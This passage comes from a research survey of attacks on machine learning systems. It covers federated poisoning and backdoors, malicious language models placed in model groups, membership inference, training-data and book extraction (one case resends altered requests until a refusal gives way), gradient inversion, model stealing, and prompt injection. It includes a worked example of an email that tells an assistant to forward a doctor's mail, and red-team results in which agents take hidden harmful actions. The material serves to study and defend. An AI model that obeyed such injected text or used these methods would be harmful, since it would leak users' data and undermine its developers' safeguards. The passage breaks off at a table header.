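Whether harmful updates add up depends on how strongly honest clients' updates counteract them. Raynal and Troncoso trained 18 honest and 2 malicious clients to recognise digits, with the attackers trying to set every parameter to zero. Under one clipping rule, a threshold of 0.5 limited the attackers but also kept honest clients from learning anything in 50 rounds. A threshold of 5 let honest clients learn quickly without an attack, but gave attackers almost complete control during one. When the clients had similar data, they still learned during the attack. Raynal and Troncoso expect the attackers to win eventually,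 but they are extrapolating from the trend. Their attackers also saw everyone else's updates before sending their own. Honest updates would counteract a backdoor on rare inputs less strongly, so small steps towards it could more plausibly add up.

Raynal and Troncoso also attacked two applications. With 2 malicious clients among 10, a model for diagnosing diabetes classified every patient as not having it. Its error rate was only 32%, because most patients in the test data were healthy, so a developer who checked only the error rate might have missed the attack. Under two of the three rules, one malicious car among 11 made a driving model always steer straight ahead. The model's error was twice that of the original study, but Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 rounds instead of 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.

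Testing a model takes much less data than training it, and the argument against behaviour rules leaves this out. About 500 random examples are enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within three percentage points, however large the model is. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) assumes that the server has a clean dataset of 1% to 4% of the total, and notes that with much more, federated learning would be unnecessary. But a small random sample contains few rare inputs, so it could miss the backdoors that are hardest to stop in other ways.

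In Raynal and Troncoso's test, a client with 10% of the digit data accepted about a third of the harmful updates it received. All the clients were honest, and "harmful" meant only that an update scored badly on the full dataset, so some of these mistakes may have mattered little. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some risk may be tolerable in advertising, but not in health care. Their argument shows that some risk remains but doesn't establish how large it is.

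### Rankings that change with the test

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences to measure how well the defences work in practice. They used two datasets, two training methods, and clients with either similar or different data, for 2,040 combinations. The table shows the average accuracy that some of the defences preserved under untargeted attacks when clients sent an update after every training step.

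| Defence | Digits, similar data | Digits, different data | Photos, similar data | Photos, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
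| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

FLAME groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise. It does better than clipping alone when clients have similar data, but worse when their data differ. Krum beats plain averaging in only one of the four columns. FLTrust does best in all four, but its server has a small clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as its own. This result suggests that a little trusted data can help a lot while still leaving a reason to collaborate.

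Clipping did almost nothing against targeted attacks, most of which were backdoors. On digits, these attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time with clipping, 76.7% with plain averaging, 29.1% with Krum and 18.8% with FLTrust. A developer who chose clipping for its results against untargeted attacks would therefore have had little protection from backdoors. Every client took part in every round, so these results are more relevant to a federation of organisations than to one made up of phones.

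The ranking of the attacks also depended on the dataset. On digits, an attack that hides small changes within the normal spread of honest updates reduced average accuracy to 57.6%, while random noise reduced it only to 66.5%. On photos, noise reduced accuracy to 50.3%, while the hidden changes reduced it only to 70.1%, compared with 71.2% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard formula made the hidden changes too small for photos, so the attacker would have had to adjust them by hand. A defence can thus score well because nobody tuned the attack to the dataset.

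### Malicious language models in a group

Developers also combine finished language models from different suppliers, so a malicious participant can contribute a whole model instead of an update. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, added one malicious model to five honest ones, each with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned for a different subject. They made models malicious in four ways: giving them harmful instructions, altering their internal activity as they ran, fine-tuning them on bad answers, and using reinforcement learning to reward bad answers.

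The models collaborated in four ways. In routing, a program called a router sends each question to one model. In text exchange, models debate or comment on one another's answers. The third approach combines the models' scores for each possible next token, and the fourth merges their parameters into a single model. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of each approach on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions.

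The malicious model lowered scores by an average of 7.94% on safety and 7.12% on reasoning. Routing had the largest average drop, 13.8%, because a question sent to the malicious model is answered by that model alone. With one router, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 73.8% to 26.0%. Averaging the models' scores for the next token caused no overall loss, since each model has only a small effect on the result. One merging method also had no loss on average because it adds a model only if that improves performance.

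Individual results were erratic. With the same router, adding a model trained to give bad answers raised the score on one safety test from 51.5% to 77.7%. The router may already have been choosing poorly among the honest models, so a change in score doesn't always measure the harm the malicious model did.

Yang and colleagues then tried to identify and isolate the malicious model. In one approach, the models voted on which member to exclude, or the router could use its second choice. In the other, an outside model scored each member's first answers and disabled the lowest scorers. They tested these defences on five datasets, but only for routing and text exchange and only against the two most damaging kinds of malicious model. On average, the defences restored 95.31% of the original performance, and the outside model did better than the group alone. On a test of whether models refuse inappropriate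 requests, the average was about 89% and the worst case about 75%.

Some groups ended up well above their original scores. One scored 64.3% on a coding test at the start, when it contained no malicious model, and ended up at 87.9%. Supervision therefore seems to improve honest groups too, so the average recovery may overstate how well it neutralises the malicious member.

The malicious models were also barely disguised. A supervisor that scored only first answers would have no reason to disable a model with a backdoor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not capture attackers who adapt in this way.

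## Experiments on what models and shared updates reveal

Honest-but-curious participants don't harm the model, but they may learn about the data other people contributed, and so may outsiders who query the model. Developers train most models without differential privacy, so researchers have to measure how much data leaks.

### Membership inference as a game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game:

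1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a larger population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set, and on tails it picks a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, queries the model and guesses how the coin fell.

The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is low, because training lowers the loss on training records. But some records are easy. A model may classify a textbook scan of a healthy heart correctly without ever training on it, and still do badly on an odd scan that it did train on. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by working out what loss to expect on each particular record:

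1. The attacker gathers data like the target's and trains many comparison models, so that half of them train on the record and half don't. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for most of their tests.
2. It notes how much confidence p each comparison model gives to the correct answer, and rescales it to log(p/(1 − p)). This is the loss in another form, and its values roughly follow a bell curve.
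3. It fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. It queries the target model and calculates how much more likely that model's score is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose the comparison models trained on a particular scan score 4 on average, the others average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 4.5 (a confidence of 98.9%), that score is about 20 times as likely if the scan was in its training data than if it wasn't. For an easy scan, both groups might average 4.5, and we couldn't infer from the same confidence whether the target had trained on it.

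Carlini and colleagues judge an attack by how many members it identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, because average accuracy can be misleading. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first exposes anyone. On a model of CIFAR-10 photographs, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely to be members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members, while LiRA identified 8.4%. At the same false positive rate, LiRA identified 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories, and 1.4% on Wikipedia text.

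Those tests favored the attacker. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, and required the attacker to set its threshold from the comparison models alone. LiRA became much weaker, and at very low false positive rates it flagged different records from one training run to the next. Jebreel and colleagues also object to giving each record even odds of being a member, since members usually make up a small part of the population an attacker would screen. If 1,000 of 100,000 patients are members, an attack with LiRA's CIFAR-10 rates would flag 84 members and 99 non-members, so more than half of its positives would be false.

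### Old text mistaken for training text

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial language model trained on, so researchers testing membership inference attacks have had to guess which texts were in the training data. One popular test set, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members of the training data and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on it just by telling old text from new.

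Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers, which never query a language model. On WikiMIA, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members (texts in the training data) at a false positive rate of 5%. A rule that checked only whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best published result on all eight datasets that the paper examined. Even a one-month gap between members and non-members was enough to help tell them apart, because scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a file label for a conference whose deadline fell in March.

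Differences in topic cause the same problem. Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested a standard attack on two sets of questions that the model had not trained on, one on general knowledge and one on mathematics. The attack still separated them with an AUC of 0.949.

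Newer work may still have this flaw. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from nudging a model's parameters away from a record and measuring how its internal activity shifts. But its non-members are questions about later events or questions paired with wrong answers, so a classifier might separate them from the members by telling familiar truths from unfamiliar or false statements.

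### Tests with known training data

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether membership inference attacks on language models fail because the attacks are weak or because the models reveal little about their training data. The researchers ran the LiRA attack at a scale no ordinary attacker could match. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a large web dataset, so members and non-members differed only by chance. When each attack used 128 comparison models and the target models were trained on their data once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady rise or fall as model size increased. Repeated training on the same data helped the attacker more. When a model made ten passes over its data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after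 the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of one document more directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 2 models with their training data and the order in which the data was used. Banaei and colleagues re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter model, replacing about 0.2% of the data with documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair was included. The institute's own run, which included neither document of any pair, served as a control.

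In the 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model and inserted once, the inserted document gained more than its partner 85.4% of the time. Its tokens became about 2.2% more likely on average. The effect is real, but small compared with how much documents vary. When the attack compared each document with its partner, its AUC was 0.767, and it identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the documents tested were members, more than 99 of every 100 it flagged would be non-members. Short, formulaic texts were easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack identified 52% of posts from the question site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

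Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a whole collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. That test used the model's exact twin, which no real attacker has. Replacing the twin with a model retrained on the same data in another order raised the number only to 14, and replacing it with the published model from just before the final stage, which anyone can download, raised it to 87.

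It is essential to compare suspected papers with non-members from the same field. After training on thousands of scientific papers, the model also assigned a higher likelihood to similar papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out, by 0.0421 in log-likelihood per token. Training on a particular paper added only 0.0232 more. Someone who used non-members from another field could easily mistake the first effect for the second, however many papers they had.

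Repeated exposure made individual papers much easier to identify:

| Copies in the training data | Added log-likelihood per token | Members identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The percentages are rough because each of the repeated groups has about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers set the threshold. The effect of inserted documents also faded during training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Post-training weakened the effect much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

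Data used for post-training are hard to detect. Zhang, Liu and Wei trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on about 2.5 million examples, after randomly setting some aside as non-members. The best of 13 detection methods had an average AUC of 0.558. It reached 0.758 on general questions after supervised fine-tuning, but only 0.491 after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model writes itself. Small experiments had overstated how well these methods work. One method's AUC fell from 0.927 with 20,000 training examples to 0.517 with a million.

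### Whether a test can prove that a text was used

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies would like to use membership inference as evidence that a model was trained on their work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can't prove this. A court would need to know how often the test wrongly flags a text the developer never used. Measuring that rate means training the same model many times without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Estimating it from other texts known to be absent from the training data doesn't work, because those texts differ from the disputed one in date or in other ways. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts fails too, because other people quote and discuss the published version, and the model may have trained on those quotations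 and discussions instead.

Their alternative is for the owner to make a random choice before publication. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and later ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the article, the newspaper's number is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top 1,000 is one in a million. This calculation doesn't require knowing anything about the model or its training data. The pairs in the OLMo 2 experiment work for the same reason, because a coin flip chose between them. Neither method helps an author whose book has already been published without this precaution.

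Watermarks, which hide a statistical pattern in the text, also have to be in place beforehand. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a 73.4% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 10% injection rate. The paper rightly treats the resulting ratio of 73 to 1 as strong forensic evidence, but a court also has to consider how plausible the accusation was before the test. If only one in 100 accused developers had used the data, a positive result would still leave the odds slightly in the developer's favour.

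*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic about ordinary texts. It selects a set of documents in which a guaranteed share are true members of the training data, without giving a verdict on any single document, and calibrates the selection on confirmed non-members. The difficulty then becomes finding non-members that resemble the disputed texts, without which the guarantee is not useful in a lawsuit.

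The parties to a lawsuit also have reasons to cheat. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a model on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original texts, which made nine attacks much less effective at detecting the originals. A developer could also deny the charge with a forged training log, and *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how to construct one for any item in the training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that an accuser can plant text on the web to make a test flag a novel that the developer never used. Even without tampering, tests often flag close neighbours of true members, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*.

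Courts may not need such tests when they can order a company to disclose its records. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

### Getting the text itself out

A model that reproduces several pages of a book gives much stronger evidence of memorization than one that reproduces a short phrase, because a long exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Reproducing a long passage also does more harm if the text was private.

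In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted random numbers in training text and recovered them from the trained models. They also recovered real credit card and social security numbers from a small model trained on Enron's emails. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, used membership inference to pick 1,800 that were likely to come from its training data, and confirmed that 604 did. Some contained people's names and contact details.

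Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that if a sequence occurs ten times in the training data, language models generate it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that occurs once. Removing duplicates is therefore an easy way to protect training data, though it doesn't protect a secret that the model memorises from a single copy.

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced text it had memorised. They collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200. Developers train chatbots to answer questions instead of continuing text, and this had previously seemed to hide what the models had memorised.

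Recent experiments have extracted whole books from language models. In 2025 Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models released in 2025. The researchers asked each model to complete a short phrase from the beginning of a book and, if that worked, repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many altered versions of the request until one worked. Claude then produced 95.8% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

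A famous novel is close to the best case for an attacker, since copies and quotations of it are all over the web and the attacker already knows how it begins. Text that a model sees only once was much harder to extract in an experiment by Hayes and colleagues. They took the 1,000 records that LiRA had flagged most strongly in one of their models, 713 of which were in the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the training record that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Detecting that a record was in the training data therefore does not show that anyone can extract it, at least from a model with 140 million parameters.

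### Reading data from an update

In federated learning, devices share model updates instead of their data, but sometimes the data can be read almost directly from the updates. Federated learning is therefore not always as private as people often describe it, even though the data never leave the device.

Suppose a network's first layer computes z = Wx + b from a record x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to one output in z, then the gradient for that output's bias is also g, and the gradient for its row of weights is g·x. Dividing the second by the first gives x exactly. For example, if a patient is 70 years old with a pulse of 80, and g is 0.5, the client sends weight gradients of 35 and 40 and a bias gradient of 0.5, and the server divides to get 70 and 80. The server needs only one output for which g isn't zero, and doesn't need comparison models or guessing.

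Averaging gradients over a batch makes individual records harder to recover. If the batch also includes a second patient, aged 30 with a pulse of 60, for whom g is 0.3, the averaged gradients are 22, 29 and 0.4. Dividing gives a patient aged 55 with a pulse of 72.5, who doesn't exist. Averaging protects records less than this example suggests, because a layer has many outputs, each of which blends the records in different proportions. In a ReLU network, some outputs respond to only one record in the batch, so their gradients reveal it exactly. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) showed that a server that only observes the updates can use this structure to recover batches of up to about 25 images exactly.

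For networks without such a first layer, the server can try to reconstruct the data from random noise. It computes the gradient that the noise would produce and adjusts the noise until the gradient matches the one it received. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* in 2019, and later versions produced recognisable photographs from larger batches. In 2021 Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed that the strongest of these attacks had assumed that the server knew the labels and certain statistics of the batch, and that they worked much less well without that knowledge. Real clients also tend to send the result of many training steps at once, as the German heart hospitals did, which makes reconstruction harder than it is from a single gradient.

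A server that breaks the protocol can avoid the puzzle, because it chooses the model that clients train. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues had the server insert a layer whose outputs all measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but switch on at different levels. The first output responds to every image brighter than level 1, the second to every image brighter than level 2, and so on. Subtracting one output's gradients from the next leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness falls between the two levels. If there is only one such image, the division from the linear layer recovers it exactly. With 1,000 equally likely brightness bands and a batch of 64 images, any given image has a 94% chance of being alone in its band.

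Secure aggregation makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since adding up many clients' updates has the same effect as using a larger batch. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in 2021 that the server can also defeat the aggregation by sending one victim a normal model and everyone else a model whose units never activate. The other clients' gradients are then zero, so the sum is the victim's update. Clients can stop this particular attack by checking that they all received the same model.

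The privacy of data on a device depends on the batch, the number of local steps and, above all, the honesty of the server.

### Poisoning that makes models leak

An attacker who contributes training data can make a model reveal more about other people's data, as *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated. To find out whether a certain photograph of a dog is in the training data, the attacker adds a few copies of it labelled "cat". The model then learns "cat" confidently if the original is absent, but less confidently if the original is present with the right label. The added copies make the difference between these two cases much larger. On CIFAR-10, eight such copies raised the share of members that LiRA identified at a 0.1% false positive rate from 7% to 59%.

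The membership attack in *Truth Serum* requires the attacker to already have the target record. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) targets secrets that the attacker has never seen, such as a social security number on a form whose layout the attacker knows. The attacker fills in copies of the form with random numbers and trains the model to assign those numbers low probability. When the model also trains on the real form, it can't fit the real number just by learning what such numbers generally look like, so it has to memorise it. The attacker then gives the model the start of the form, and the model fills in the rest.

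This raised the probability that a model would produce the secret from between 1% and 4% to between 70% and 92%. In the best cases, Al Mamun and colleagues recovered every secret from language models and 90% from models that also process images. An attacker who can't change the training procedure can put specially chosen tokens in front of each fake form, so that ordinary training has nearly the same effect. This version recovered up to 86% of secrets. In federated learning, a single malicious client recovered up to 100% of an honest client's secrets by querying the shared model. Protecting updates from the server wouldn't have helped, because the attack came from another client.

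Training with differential privacy stopped the models from reproducing the secrets. Al Mamun and colleagues then listed candidate numbers and measured the model's loss on each one and on its near neighbours. The true number stood out because its neighbours all had a higher loss, and this worked at noise levels that kept the models useful. The theorem covers every way of examining a model, so the guarantees in those tests were too weak to exclude the attack. A model's failure to reproduce a secret is therefore poor evidence that the secret is safe. The attacker needs access to losses and enough prior knowledge to keep the list short, since a nine-digit number has a billion possible values.

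### Copying the model

Queries can also reveal the model's own parameters. If a service returns w·x + b for any input x with d features, an attacker can first send all zeros to get b. The attacker then sends d inputs, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, and subtracts b from each answer to get one weight. This recovers the whole model with d + 1 queries. In 2016, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used similar equations to copy models from commercial prediction services.

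Neural networks take far more effort. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters almost perfectly, using about 3 million queries. Nobody has come close to doing this with a whole commercial language model, but in 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues stole one layer. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, say 2,000 of them, into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 2,000 independent ways, however many prompts the attacker sends. Counting those ways gives the layer's width, and the same calculation gives its parameters, up to a change of coordinates. The researchers spent less than $20 on each of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and they estimated that stealing the same layer of GPT-3.5-Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on options that let users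 adjust and inspect token scores, which OpenAI and Google restricted afterwards.

An attacker who wants only a model's abilities can train a new model on its answers instead of recovering its parameters. In 2019 Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied language models built for specific tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, for a few hundred dollars in queries. The copies were only slightly worse than the originals, even when the queries were random strings of words. Recent accusations of large-scale distillation between AI companies concern the same basic method. Restricting access to token scores doesn't stop this kind of copying, because the new model learns from the answers, which the service has to provide to its customers.

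## Experiments with hostile inputs to models in use

An attacker who has a model's parameters, whether stolen or published, can calculate which inputs will fool it. Training uses gradients to find how each parameter affects the loss, and the attacker can use the same calculation to find how each part of the input affects the output. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of a scan's 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "diseased" if the total is above zero. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the right direction lowers the total by 1. A scan that scored 0.6 would then score −0.4, and the model would classify it as healthy, though a doctor would probably not notice the change.

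Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014) showed that deliberately altered inputs can make trained classifiers fail. Many published defences followed, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Some defences only made it hard to compute the gradient that the standard attack uses, so an attacker could still succeed by estimating the gradient another way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine recent defences were of this kind, and defeated six of them completely and one partly. Training on altered inputs has given lasting protection only when an attack algorithm recomputes those inputs as the model changes. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

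### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection exploits the way a service assembles a language model's input. The service joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails, files or web pages into a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each piece came from, and models learn in training to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over the rest, but nothing in the model enforces that priority. A database, by contrast, can receive a command separately from the values it applies to, so it won't run a customer's name as a command.

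An injection is direct if it comes from the user and indirect if it comes from material the model reads. As an example of an indirect injection, suppose a clinic gives a doctor an assistant that can read her email and send messages, and she asks it to summarise her new mail.

1. The assistant fetches twelve messages. Eleven are from patients and colleagues, and one is from a stranger.
2. The stranger's message includes a line asking the assistant to forward the other eleven to an outside address.
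3. The line enters the model's input along with everything else. If the model treats it as part of the task, it forwards the messages.
4. The doctor receives an ordinary summary and has no reason to look further.

The leak requires the assistant to have access to private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel. If the assistant couldn't read the patients' messages, it would have nothing to leak. If it read only text the doctor trusted, the stranger couldn't give it instructions. If it couldn't send anything, the data would stay in the clinic.

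Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example and points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Restricting the assistant to approved network services may not prevent data theft. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if email is one of those services, the assistant can still send the stolen data out in a plausible-looking message.

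### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test defences against a fixed collection of known injections. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked 12 published defences with methods suited to each one. Their automated attacks generated texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best ones to generate more. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

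The table shows three defences against prompt injection. Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which some of the material an agent reads contains injections. The known-attack figure for PIGuard comes from a test in *ATrust* (2026) that used a different underlying model.

| Defence | How it works | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
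| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 1.2% | 71% |

PIGuard performed better than the three other detectors, each of which failed more than 90% of the time. Many successful injections looked like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block genuine notices. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

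Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the document it read probably caused that action. The automated search got past MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario.

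These rates measure success after many rounds of search, not the chance that a single email will work. The automated attacker could also see a detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually couldn't. But the human competitors succeeded with only limited information. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks but can't make a system robust.

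Detectors can also make an agent less useful, and the loss depends on the detector. In *ATrust*'s test, adding PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70.9% to 49.3%. *CT0* (2026) tested two guards on an agent. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and 16 of 64 attack attempts succeeded. It completed 13 tasks with one guard, which let 4 attempts succeed, and 22 tasks with the other, which let 2 succeed. The test used only two fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker might do much better against either guard.

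### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios where agents used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

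Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than they would otherwise be because an attack also had to stay hidden to count as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in roughly half of those cases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found similar weaknesses in an earlier large competition.

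More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attribute more of the difference to how each company trains its models than to capability. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks selected from those that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by developing attacks against a robust model, even if the eventual target is less robust.

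Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. The bound holds for the information attackers have, but not necessarily for their skill, because the average includes the failures of beginners and the early drafts of experts. In a separate Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks, 4.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

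### Results for 2026 models

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 competition attacks that had worked on several models. In the results Anthropic published in September 2026, a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 24% to 53% for most of the others.

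Success rates varied widely between tasks around the 1.0% average. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and never when it used other tools. In about half of the coding runs, a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The result is therefore a better measure of the service that customers use than of Fable 5.1 alone, although the two models had similar failure rates.

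OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model failed against only 0.21% of indirect attacks. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often.

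Benchmark scores can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in an earlier version of the Gray Swan test. In the September version, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, it failed 4.8% of the time. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. The company warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

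A system that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code that recorded no successful attacks in 720 runs. A researcher's tailored attack then worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts against an email assistant failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, a success rate above 0.05% would be unlikely. But they can't rule out a new kind of attack, and Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security firm PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

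### Why a low rate may still be unsafe

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Real attack attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while in others the first attack succeeds. The table compares measured results with those expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat.

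| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
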